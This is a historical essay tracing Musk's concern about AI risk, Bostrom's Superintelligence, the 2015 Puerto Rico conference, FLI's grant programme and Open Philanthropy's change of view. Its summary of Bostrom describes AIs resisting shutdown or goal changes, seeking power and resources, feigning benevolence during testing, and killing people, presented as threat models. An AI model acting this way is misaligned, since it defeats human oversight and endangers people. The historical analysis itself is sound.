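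Over lunch in the canteen, Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk sat silent for almost a minute, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from Isaacson's (2023) biography of him. He decided that Hassabis might be right and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it.

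Hassabis had found a gap in Musk's plan. A colony on Mars would protect humanity from a world war or an asteroid strike because those disasters would stay on Earth, but it would be of little use against a hostile AI that could build rockets. Musk could see this without accepting any claim about a hard takeoff or when general AI would arrive.

Accounts differ on whether the danger from AI was new to Musk. R&D World quotes Hassabis as saying that Musk "just hadn't thought about this problem". In an older version, from Financial Advisor's *Elon Musk Takes On AI*, Musk raised the danger himself. He told Hassabis that people needed Mars partly as a refuge in case AI turned on them, and Hassabis replied that the AI would come too.

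Each version flatters one of the two men. Hassabis's is more likely, because Musk later gave a similar account when he had no reason to give Hassabis credit. In his *Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI, filed in a San Francisco court, Musk wrote that he became "increasingly concerned" after this conversation, which leaves room for some earlier worry. He also recalled in 2015 that at college he had picked AI as one of five things that would most change humanity, but many people have thought AI important without expecting it to kill people.

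Musk may have trusted the warning more because it came from a founder of DeepMind, who seemed to be arguing against his own interest by telling a possible investor that his technology could destroy humanity. But the warning also made DeepMind sound very important, and Musk later invested.

### An investor who wanted to watch

Weiss (2014) reported in *Elon Musk* that Musk had invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, a company that Moskovitz and Thiel's fund had also backed. In a CNBC interview on 17 June 2014, Musk said he wasn't looking for a return and wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on".

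Less Wrong readers discussed the interview in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. One couldn't see how investing would help, but guessed that a company might tell its investors things it wouldn't tell other people. Another pointed out that Musk's good intentions would do no good if his money helped somebody build unsafe AI. Their doubts were reasonable, and he did profit when Google bought DeepMind. Still, Metz and colleagues report that the investment broke his informal rule against backing companies he didn't run, so he probably had some special reason for making it.

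Musk had also been arguing about AI with Larry Page, then the head of Google. The two had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. A few weeks after the lunch with Hassabis, Musk told Page about DeepMind. He kept raising the dangers of AI in their late-night conversations, but Page was dismissive.

At the end of 2013 Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis on Skype. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him, according to Isaacson. Hassabis sold to Google anyway, and news of the deal came out in January 2014.

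More than six months before he recommended Bostrom's book, Musk was therefore already alarmed enough to try to buy an AI company. But his remark to Hassabis was about who would control AI. He could have objected to Google owning DeepMind even if he had thought the technology itself was safe.

His public warnings began a few months later. Emerj, a technology research site whose founder tried to collect everything Musk had said about AI risk, found nothing earlier than a filmed conversation with the investor Steve Jurvetson in April 2014. That conversation was mostly jokes about *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on people. In the June interview, Musk called AI dangerous and mentioned the same film. When the presenters asked what anybody could do about the danger, he said he didn't know.

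*Silicon Valley Sharknado* (Dowd 2014), a New York Times column from July, quotes Musk comparing the danger to a Monty Python sketch: "Nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition." He had used the same line on CNBC in June, so the column probably repeats that warning and shouldn't count as another one.

| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Musk discusses AI with Hassabis and invests in DeepMind | Later recollections |
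| Late 2013 | Musk tries to buy DeepMind before Google does | Later recollections |
| April 2014 | He jokes about AI and *The Terminator* | Video |
| 17 June 2014 | He calls AI dangerous on CNBC | Broadcast |
| **3 August 2014** | **He recommends *Superintelligence*** | **Tweet** |
| 6 October 2014 | He imagines an AI that gets rid of spam by getting rid of people | Video |
| 24 October 2014 | He compares building AI to summoning a demon | Video |
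| January 2015 | He gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute | Announcement at the time |
| July 2015, or possibly 2013 | Page calls him a "speciesist" | Later recollections |

The CNBC interview alone shows that Musk was worried before he recommended the book. He could have read it by June only if he had a very early copy, and even an early copy would not explain what he did in 2012 and 2013.

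Musk tweeted that the book was "worth reading" and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also reprints a second tweet from the same day, in which Musk hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

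ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) describes Musk's comments and Bostrom's book. The book would not go on sale in the United States until 1 September, so Musk had either gone to some trouble to read it or been sent a copy. He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a book on the same danger, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

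### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom's first claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In an example he first used in 2003, somebody gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI may understand that nobody wants a planet full of paperclips, but that knowledge doesn't change its goal.

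He then argues that most goals give an AI reasons to seek power. Whatever its final goal, it will usually be more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent and gets more resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The paperclip maker would have reason to harm people even without hating them, because they might turn it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use.

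How suddenly an AI could become powerful depends on the speed of its improvement, which Bostrom writes as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI does all the work on its own design, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the effort. If improvements stay equally hard to find, its intelligence grows exponentially. If they become twice as hard to find each time its intelligence doubles, it grows linearly. The formula didn't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson, because nobody knew either number.

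Bostrom argues that people must solve the control problem before they build a superintelligence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* quotes his preface, where he writes that "we will only get one chance". An AI with the wrong goals would stop anyone from replacing it or changing them. Testing it first might not help, because it might pretend to be benevolent.

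Giving an AI a harmless instruction might not help either. Bostrom warned of perverse instantiation, in which an AI does what it was told in a way nobody intended. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He thought people could in principle build a superintelligence that protected human values, but that doing so looked very difficult.

Most of this was already in the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper. Bostrom worked it out at much greater length, and he was an Oxford philosopher. Anyone the book persuaded accepted much the same argument that had not persuaded Karnofsky to support the institute in 2012.

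### What Musk repeated

Two months after recommending the book, Musk spoke at a Vanity Fair conference, where an interviewer asked why advances in machine intelligence were dangerous. He mentioned a superintelligence engaged in recursive self-improvement, and then one whose utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how well they meet a goal) was bad for humanity. His example was an AI whose goal is to get rid of spam email and which concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans.

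This was a change from June. In the films Musk had cited, the machines turn against their makers like human enemies. The spam filter carries out a sensible-sounding task too literally, without hostility, which is what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. If the book changed how Musk thought about AI, this is the best evidence of it.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because both technical terms were common in Yudkowsky's circle long before the book came out. Musk could have picked them up from Barrat or Hassabis. He may also have known them in June but kept his language simple for a television audience.

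Musk left out the argument about power. In his example, the AI kills people because they are the source of the spam, so a designer might hope to avoid the danger by choosing a goal that has nothing to do with people. Bostrom's paperclip example is more worrying because the AI has a reason to kill people even though its goal has nothing to do with them.

Musk came closer to the control problem later that October, in a talk at MIT. He compared AI researchers to a man in a story who draws a pentagram, brings holy water and feels sure he can control the demon. He said he was inclined to favor some national and international regulatory oversight. In March 2015, at a forum in China, he compared AI to nuclear energy, which he said is easy to release but hard to contain safely. He argued that people should therefore put vastly more effort into AI safety than into advancing AI. By then he had also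 recommended an article about superintelligence on the website Wait But Why, so other writers may have influenced even these remarks.

The book also did not change one of Musk's older worries. In the 2024 complaint, he said he had believed since Google bought DeepMind that advanced AI was especially dangerous in the hands of a closed, profit-making company. Bostrom's main argument applies no matter who builds a superintelligence, because one with the wrong goals would be just as deadly if it belonged to a charity.

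### When did Page call him a "speciesist"?

The best-known story about Musk's concern is about an argument with Page and doesn't involve a book. At one of his birthday parties in the Napa Valley, Musk told Page that machines might wipe out humanity. Page accused him of being a "speciesist", somebody who favors his own species over intelligent machines.

Isaacson places the argument at Musk's party in 2013. Metz and colleagues place it in July 2015, beside a fire pit on the first night of a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday. Musk gave the date as 2013 in his complaint, then said 2015 in court two years later.

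The complaint adds little support for 2013. It presents a warning from Musk as a direct quotation, but the wording is almost identical to Isaacson's paraphrase of what Musk said. Musk's lawyers seem to have taken the passage from the biography, so the two are one source.

Isaacson is also unreliable on the order of events in this period. After the sale, DeepMind had a safety board that met only once, at SpaceX. Isaacson writes that Musk gave up on the board and then turned to President Obama, whom he met in May 2015. But Metz and colleagues, who spoke to three people familiar with the board meeting, date it to 14 August 2015, after Musk had met Obama. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby also said in the interview with Mounk that the board met in 2015.

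The New York Times reporters interviewed two of the party's guests, and they write that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. Fortune (2023) reports that Page praised Musk's Mars plan at a TED event, which took place in 2014. Page could have praised the plan after a heated argument, but his praise fits better with a break that came after the event.

The insult therefore more likely dates from July 2015, although the two men had been disagreeing for at least two years by then. They may also have had the same argument at two parties, since Musk brought up the subject so often.

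If the insult came in July 2015, it followed Musk's recommendation of the book by eleven months and his gift by six, so it can't explain either. If it came in 2013, he was already arguing passionately about extinction before the book appeared.

Page has not publicly given his side. According to The New York Times, he told Musk that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why machine consciousness should be worth less than human consciousness, and Musk answered that he was "pro-human".

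Page's question is serious, and Musk's answer is more a declaration of loyalty than an argument. Bostrom's book contains a better reply. If intelligence can be combined with any goal, the winner of such a competition might care only about paperclips, and it might not be conscious at all. Even someone who valued machine minds as much as human ones would have reason to fear that outcome. There is no record of Musk saying this, though he may have said more at the party than the guests remembered.

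### What Musk told the court

Musk gave the quarrel a much larger role on 28 April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He had co-founded the AI laboratory in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and accused Altman and others of betraying its purpose as a nonprofit. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him telling the jury that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'".

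Musk testified to this under oath, but he was asking for more than $150 billion, and his case was stronger if he had started OpenAI out of fear for humanity. The story predates the lawsuit, though. The New York Times reported in December 2023, two months before he filed his first complaint, that he called the insult "the last straw".

Musk had plenty of grievances before the last straw. He had lost DeepMind to Google, and he distrusted the man who now controlled it. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes Hassabis as a huge theme in the emails and texts released in the case. Roytburg also reports Musk as saying that his fears crystallised when he met Page in 2015, but they must have begun earlier, because he had already been warning the public for more than a year.

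OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, attacked Musk's motives. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt suggested Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. He also asked whether anybody but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting with Obama was about AI safety. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman later testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. On the question of control, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk said in his own testimony that he had sought a majority stake at first, but that it would have shrunk as OpenAI took on more shareholders.

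Musk's desire for control is consistent with fear of AI, since someone who believed that AI could kill everyone, and who trusted himself more than Page or Altman, would want control. But a competitor with no fear of AI would also have wanted to keep it away from Google, which makes Musk's safety warnings harder to interpret.

Fortune instead attributes the end of Musk and Page's friendship to Musk recruiting Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists, for OpenAI. That could explain why the two fell out for good, but not why Musk wanted to start a laboratory.

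The court never decided whose account was right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted its verdict. The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* reports that the case was heading to appeal.

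Even if Musk's testimony is all true, it explains why he helped start OpenAI, but not why he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute that January.

### What was left for the book to do

Musk already believed AI was dangerous when he read *Superintelligence*, and the book seems to have strengthened that belief. It also gave him a more respectable source to cite than *The Terminator*. Hassabis had probably convinced him of the danger in 2012, and Mallaby also dates Musk's fear to their first meeting. After reading the book, Musk called the danger "increasingly probable", and by October he could describe how a machine without malice might kill people.

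The book may have had more influence on what Musk did about the danger than on whether he believed in it. Before August 2014, his known spending on AI had gone to companies building it, and in June he had no answer when CNBC asked what anybody could do. Bostrom presented control as an unsolved problem people could work on in advance, and seven months after that interview Musk was paying researchers to work on it. The timing is consistent with the book having influenced him, but by then other people were also telling him where his money could help.

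## How did Musk's alarm become $10 million in research grants?

Max Tegmark did more than anyone else to give Musk something to fund. When Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a few months old and planning a conference on AI safety. Government agencies were funding almost no research on the subject, and FLI's founders hoped the conference would persuade someone to do so. Tegmark saw Musk's tweet and contacted him.

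*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the fullest account of what followed. Tegmark wrote it two years later, as an admirer of Musk who had wanted his money. Pages from 2015 confirm the public dates, but Tegmark is the only source for the private conversations.

### An hour on Skype

Tegmark's New Year's resolution for 2014 was not to complain about anything unless he had seriously considered what he could do about it. One of his oldest complaints was that technology was becoming powerful faster than people were learning to manage it. That January, during a tour for his book on physics, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a nonprofit to work on the problem. She insisted on a positive name, and the Christian Science Monitor quotes him saying that this was why they had not called it the Existential Risk Institute.

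Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist, joined them over dinner in Santa Cruz on 22 January. The next week Tegmark visited DeepMind in London, just after Google had bought it, and left with a gut feeling that Hassabis might succeed in building general AI. The following evening Tegmark described his plan to Jaan Tallinn on Skype, and within an hour Tallinn had agreed to donate up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, soon became the fifth founder.

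Tallinn had read Yudkowsky for most of a year before he gave the Singularity Institute $5,000. By 2014 he no longer needed convincing of the danger, and Tegmark was a friend, so he only had to decide whether FLI was worth backing. He also helped pay for the conference. Afterward, he joked to Tegmark that FLI was the best investment he had ever made.

### What Musk agreed to first

Tegmark and Musk spoke by phone a few weeks after the tweet. Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board and to attend the conference. He also said he might fund a research programme that FLI could announce there. Tegmark doesn't say which of them first suggested money, but they were discussing it about four months before the conference opened.

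They met in October at MIT, moments after the talk in which Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. Musk, FLI's likeliest donor, had spent an hour on space exploration and made the remark in reply to a student's question at the end, but most of the press reported only that. Tegmark wanted AI researchers to find common ground, and he thought this kind of coverage made them angry with one another. So FLI barred journalists from the conference and adopted the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what.

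### Why AI researchers came

Tegmark telephoned large numbers of AI researchers that autumn and winter. He wanted enough prominent people to accept that others would follow.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven. It included all three founders of DeepMind; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; and Bart Selman and Eric Horvitz, who had led a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main scientific society. Invited researchers could see that respected colleagues took the event seriously. Some committee members may have contributed little more than their names, since Norvig and Horvitz do not appear in the page's programme or group photograph, or among the participants' biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015).

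The programme also gave people reasons to come even if they thought AI risk was nonsense. On Saturday 3 January, economists and others discussed how to share the gains from automation without harming workers. Monday's session was about law. The organisers wrote that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, the makers would face 16,000 lawsuits instead of being thanked for the lives saved.

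The organisers gave superintelligence one main session, on Sunday afternoon, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" That morning, Hassabis and other developers discussed how and when people might build human-level AI. The organisers asked them to leave questions about ethics and machines' goals until the afternoon, so researchers could discuss their own work before anyone asked whether it might kill people. Each weekend afternoon also had more than two hours for small groups and free time on the beach.

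About 80 people attended, according to FLI's review of its year (Conn 2015). The photograph shows at least ten people from Google and DeepMind, including Google's general counsel and Ilya Sutskever, whom Musk later recruited for OpenAI. Most of the people who had been making the case for AI risk were there too. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke in the Sunday afternoon session, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's most persistent critic, also came, but the programme lists him only on the economics panel. He apparently had no billed part in the Sunday session, which covered the question he and Yudkowsky had argued about since 2008.

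The Future of Humanity Institute sent much of its research staff, and its notice from that month gives a second participant's account of the discussion, which covered short-term and long-term issues. Bostrom spoke about research on making superintelligence safe, and his Oxford colleague Michael Osborne spoke about automation and jobs. In the notice, the institute celebrated the AI community's growing acceptance of work that it and its funders had been "pushing for so hard".

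Tegmark likewise reports remarkable agreement that the field needed more safety research. Both accounts come from people who had worked to bring about that agreement. Tegmark also quotes an email from Selman, who had helped to organise the conference and said he had never seen a better organised or more exciting scientific meeting. The rule that encouraged people to speak freely also makes it hard for outsiders to learn how many had doubts. Robohub (2015), a robotics news site, wrote that some would call the conference "secretive", but added that several speakers had put their presentations online.

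### "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

Musk nearly withdrew six days before the conference. In a call on 27 December, he told Tegmark, "I don't think this is gonna work."

Musk was afraid that a safety research programme would create a false sense of security, letting reckless researchers pay lip service to safety and carry on as before. Tegmark argued that the programme would make the subject respectable and draw more AI researchers into it. The call then dropped, and Musk followed up with an email saying that the documents looked fine and that he would give $5 million over three years. He added, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

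This email is the best evidence of when Musk committed, because Tegmark quotes it instead of relying on his memory of the call. It does not explain why Musk changed his mind. Tegmark's reported answer addresses only part of the objection. More safety researchers might find ways to make AI less dangerous, but a grant programme can't force a reckless developer to use them. Musk may have decided the research was worth having anyway, or Tegmark may have made other points he left out of the book.

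Musk approved the detailed plans in Tegmark's hotel room in Puerto Rico. Fifteen minutes before the session where he was due to announce the gift, his assistant called to say he might not be able to. SpaceX was two days from a launch in which it hoped to land part of a rocket on a ship for the first time, and its staff didn't want other news about Musk to distract from it. Aguirre pointed out that the AI researchers didn't want publicity either, so Musk announced a large donation without giving a figure, and Tegmark asked the audience to keep it secret for the time being.

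| Date | What happened | What Musk had committed |
|---|---|---|
| August or September 2014 | First phone call with Tegmark | Possible funding, no amount |
| **27 December 2014** | **Second thoughts, then the email** | **$5 million, perhaps $10 million** |
| 4 January 2015 | Announcement to the conference | A large sum, amount kept secret |
| 11 January 2015 | Musk tweets a link to the open letter | No change |
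| 15 January 2015 | Public announcement | $10 million |
| 22 January 2015 | FLI opens applications | No change |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI names 37 winning teams | Most of a $7 million first round |

### What the open letter left out

Before leaving Puerto Rico, almost everybody signed an open letter. Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute had first drafted the letter and a longer list of research priorities that went with it. Participants revised the list at the conference.

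The signatories called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. Tegmark points out that the most alarming word in the letter was "pitfalls". The letter avoided the claims that had caused most of the arguments, such as those about extinction and a hard takeoff, so someone worried about bugs in self-driving cars could sign it alongside Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's institute still benefited from the letter. Muehlhauser (2015), in *February 2015 Newsletter*, told supporters that the letter cited several of the institute's papers. In 2012, Karnofsky had counted the institute's lack of impressive endorsements against it. Now some of the best-known people in AI had signed a document that treated its work as part of a research field, though citing a paper is much weaker than endorsing its conclusions.

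On 11 January, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Tallinn's Cambridge centre, reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter. They included the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious, and Thomas Dietterich, president of the scientific society whose panel Selman and Horvitz had led. Musk also signed, and tweeted a link to the letter. More than 8,000 people eventually added their names online, and volunteers checked the list by hand to remove fake names such as "Skynet" and "HAL 9000".

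The first 70 names are better evidence of expert opinion than the later 8,000, because the public could sign as well. But even the first 70 agreed only that safety research was worth doing, not that a catastrophe was at all likely.

### Did the researchers persuade Musk?

On 15 January, Musk publicly explained his gift. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and so was committing $10 million.

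The dates don't fit if he meant the letter persuaded him. He offered the money on 27 December, before the conference opened and before anybody there had signed the letter. He had called AI dangerous on television six months earlier, and had probably been worried since his lunch with Hassabis in 2012.

Planning the conference gave Tegmark a reason to approach Musk, a programme to show him and a date by which Musk had to decide. What the researchers said in Puerto Rico came too late to affect Musk's offer, although it could have stopped him from withdrawing it. The conference also often gets credit for the gift, but this is true only in a loose sense. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, the interviewer says that the conference "resulted in" the gift, and the Future of Humanity Institute called the gift an outcome of the conference.

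Musk's words also have a weaker meaning that fits the dates. He said he agreed with the researchers, which could have been true for years. Hassabis, who had probably first given him the worry, was a leading AI researcher.

Musk had made up his mind about the danger long before, so the researchers' support may have mattered more in persuading him that money could help. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he didn't know what anybody could do about AI. By December, Tegmark could offer him a list of research projects and a conference full of people able to carry them out. A grant programme for AI researchers is useless if none of them will apply, so their willingness to take part was a good reason to fund one.

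Musk also had a tactical reason to put the researchers first. Tegmark had presented the gift as a way to make AI safety respectable within the field, and AI researchers would probably welcome a donor who said he was following their advice more than one who had compared them to a man summoning a demon. There is no sign that Tegmark suggested the wording, but it suited his purpose.

### Three hundred applications

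The gift was large for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so $10 million would have funded both for five years. Musk instead gave the money to an institute less than a year old, which would award it by open competition.

Tegmark and Aguirre of FLI had spent a decade running similar competitions for physics grants, and they opened applications a week after the public announcement. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) invited AI researchers to apply, along with people working on AI from economics, law, ethics or policy.

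Applicants had until 1 March to send a short summary, a draft budget and their CVs. FLI then asked the more promising ones for full proposals by 17 May. They could seek money for a single project or for a research centre. A panel of AI professors and other researchers reviewed the proposals and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and later added money.

Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total. Tegmark was amazed, because the subject was new and the deadline short. Many researchers were clearly willing to attach their names to AI safety, but they didn't necessarily share Musk's fears. Researchers generally need funding, and the call was broad enough that somebody who studied automation and jobs could apply without any view on superintelligence.

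On 1 July FLI announced awards to 37 teams, about one applicant in eight. Crowe (2015) reported in *Elon Musk Donates Millions to Protect Humans from Artificial Intelligence* that the teams would share $7 million over three years, an average of about $190,000 each. Most teams planned to start work by September.

The winners included Dietterich, who had sat on the law and ethics panel in Puerto Rico, and Manuela Veloso, another AI researcher. Some overlap between the guests and the winners was hard to avoid, since FLI had tried to invite the leading people in a small field. Another award went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre. The two universities already housed Bostrom's institute and the centre Tallinn had co-founded, so Musk's programme partly built on groundwork that earlier donors had paid for.

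Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the first round's $7 million. That leaves about $5.8 million from Musk, close to the $6 million of his money that FLI had planned to award.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Musk's pledge | $10 million |
| First-round awards, July 2015 | About $7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's part of those awards | $1.186 million |
| Remainder, presumably from Musk | About $5.8 million |
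| Left of his pledge for later | About $4.2 million |

FLI promised these sums to the teams and planned to pay them over periods of up to three years. It also called Musk's own gift a "pledge" in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015). The $10 million is therefore the amount Musk promised in January 2015, and FLI had awarded a little under 60 per cent of it by that July.

### Killer robots and lip service

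FLI had trouble keeping the public discussion as calm as the letter. Newspapers reported that Musk and Stephen Hawking had signed it to prevent a robot uprising, and illustrated the story with murderous androids. Tegmark responded to this kind of coverage when FLI announced the July grants. According to ZME Science, he said the trouble with the *Terminator* scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI", not that it would happen.

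FLI's main donor had used that film to explain his own fears on television a year earlier. Tegmark rejected the film but took the danger seriously. In his book he argues that a superintelligent AI with a precisely defined goal could better achieve it by eliminating people, which is close to Bostrom's view. He chose to present the subject to AI researchers as a set of technical problems. That made it easier for them to join in, but someone who read only the letter and the grant announcement might not have realised that some organisers feared extinction.

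Tegmark remembers the July coverage as the first that was fairly nuanced and had no killer-robot pictures. But the change was modest, since Fortune (2015) still opened its report on the grants with the fears of Hawking, Bill Gates and Musk, and Crowe's headline was about protecting humans from AI.

Musk's objection about lip service was harder to answer than the headlines were. As evidence that the programme worked, Tegmark cites the scores of technical papers on AI safety that researchers published over the next two years, many of them with FLI's money, and the dozens of workshops they held, often at ordinary AI conferences. At one workshop in January 2017, the grant winners showed many slides of equations. Moshe Vardi, an AI professor at Rice University, joked that he knew FLI had created a research field once the meetings got boring. By that measure, Tegmark had kept the promise he made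 on the phone. But Musk had been worried about the researchers who would ignore such work, and the number of papers is little evidence of what those researchers did.

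## What changed Open Philanthropy's mind between 2012 and 2016?

After his 2012 critique, Holden Karnofsky kept asking why so few experts endorsed the Singularity Institute's argument. He had guessed that they knew a strong rebuttal and hadn't bothered to give it. By early 2015 he thought most of them had never engaged with the argument. In 2016 he made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy, which was still part of GiveWell.

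Holden Karnofsky's long 2016 account for Open Philanthropy describes step by step how his views changed. He wrote it after he had become an advocate, so he could easily have remembered the change as more direct than it was. But readers can check parts of it against updates he and his colleagues published along the way.

### Colleagues with no objection

GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, and Karnofsky began meeting more people who worked in AI and machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. These colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

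This was second-hand evidence, and people can be right to dismiss an idea even if they have never put their reasons into words. Still, it counted against his guess, because an expert with a strong rebuttal should have been able to give a friend the gist of it.

He also kept talking to the institute, by then called MIRI. On 27 October 2013 he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, together with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript. After another conversation with MIRI in early 2014, he was more confident that its staff did not rely on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. They generally expected to give positive reasons for thinking that the key events had at least a 1 or 10 per cent chance. He also thought MIRI had become better run.

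### A guess in June 2014

In January 2014 GiveWell began a shallow investigation of AI risk. It published notes from conversations with three senior computer scientists. The conversation with Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon covered privacy and data sharing as well as very advanced AI (GiveWell 2014), and the one with Stuart Russell covered attitudes among AI researchers (GiveWell 2014). GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) records Dietterich's view that the AI community was concerned about the risks advanced AI might pose to society.

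Much depends on which risks he meant. In June, Berger (2014) wrote in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that most academic AI researchers did not seem to see powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. They were more willing to prepare for accidents in crucial systems or for crime that used AI.

Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell, put AI third on his list of global catastrophic risks to work on, after biosecurity and research on geoengineering. He was inclined to defer to the majority of experts and expected AI to get less money than the other two. But he hadn't seen any rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that justified the majority's lack of concern. He suggested that paying for one could be valuable even if it showed that the majority was right.

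Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He wanted to know whether the lack of activity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now", and guessed that it didn't. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify work with a relatively low probability of having any effect. That brought him closer to the supporters he had argued with in 2012, although a low probability is still much higher than an infinitesimal one.

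So he was already leaning towards the cause before *Superintelligence* went on sale. His 2016 account quotes the June guess accurately but leaves out Berger's disagreement.

### A book he expected researchers to ignore

Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's book before it came out. He thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

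The book instead got a lot of favourable attention, some of it from public figures such as Musk. By July 2015 Bill Gates had sided with Musk. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) quotes Gates saying that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. But neither man was an AI researcher, so Karnofsky couldn't learn from their support what the experts thought.

Russell's support was more useful to him, because Russell was a leading AI researcher and specifically agreed that there was a value alignment problem. GiveWell considered "The Myth of AI", an Edge.org discussion of the book, broadly representative of the case against worrying. Russell thought many of the critiques in it missed the most compelling arguments. Some discussed conscious machines driven by negative emotions, whereas Bostrom's concern was a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. GiveWell agreed with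 Russell and found the critics' arguments "largely unconvincing".

Karnofsky also noticed that no AI researcher seemed to be using his argument about tools and agents, which he had thought was the most likely explanation for their silence. Yudkowsky had already told him in 2012 that leading researchers hadn't proposed it, and now they had passed up a much better opportunity to do so.

His friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. This is probably the best evidence in his account, because people who hadn't heard an argument couldn't have been withholding a rebuttal to it. But it was still an impression he got from people he happened to know.

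In 2016 Karnofsky said his most dramatic update came from the book and its reception. Posts from the time give more prominence to the Puerto Rico conference. In October 2014, Open Philanthropy was investigating AI only at a lower depth, and Howie Lempel, who ran the investigation, worked mainly on biosecurity and geoengineering. The following March, Open Philanthropy (2015) called the conference "a major update" and mentioned the book only as a source of the arguments. MIRI also dated the turning point to the conference.

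The two versions are compatible. GiveWell had paused its investigation when it heard about the conference, so a change in Karnofsky's own opinion that autumn would not necessarily have changed its plans. But nothing published at the time confirms that the book affected him more than the conference did.

Lempel and Steinhardt attended the Puerto Rico conference for Open Philanthropy. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy took the open letter as fairly clear evidence that many experts saw real risks and thought useful research could begin. Karnofsky was more careful in 2016, writing that the letter was too broad to endorse Bostrom's arguments, but that everything he knew by then, including reports from the conference, had "falsified" his guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments. "Falsified" is too strong, because an expert could have had a good rebuttal and not brought it up. According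 to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), Karnofsky and his colleagues were convinced shortly after the conference that the cause was important, but were still unsure about the details of some key people's views.

### Agents began to look easier than tools

Karnofsky's other reason was that, as he learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, he became less confident that people would build tools rather than agents.

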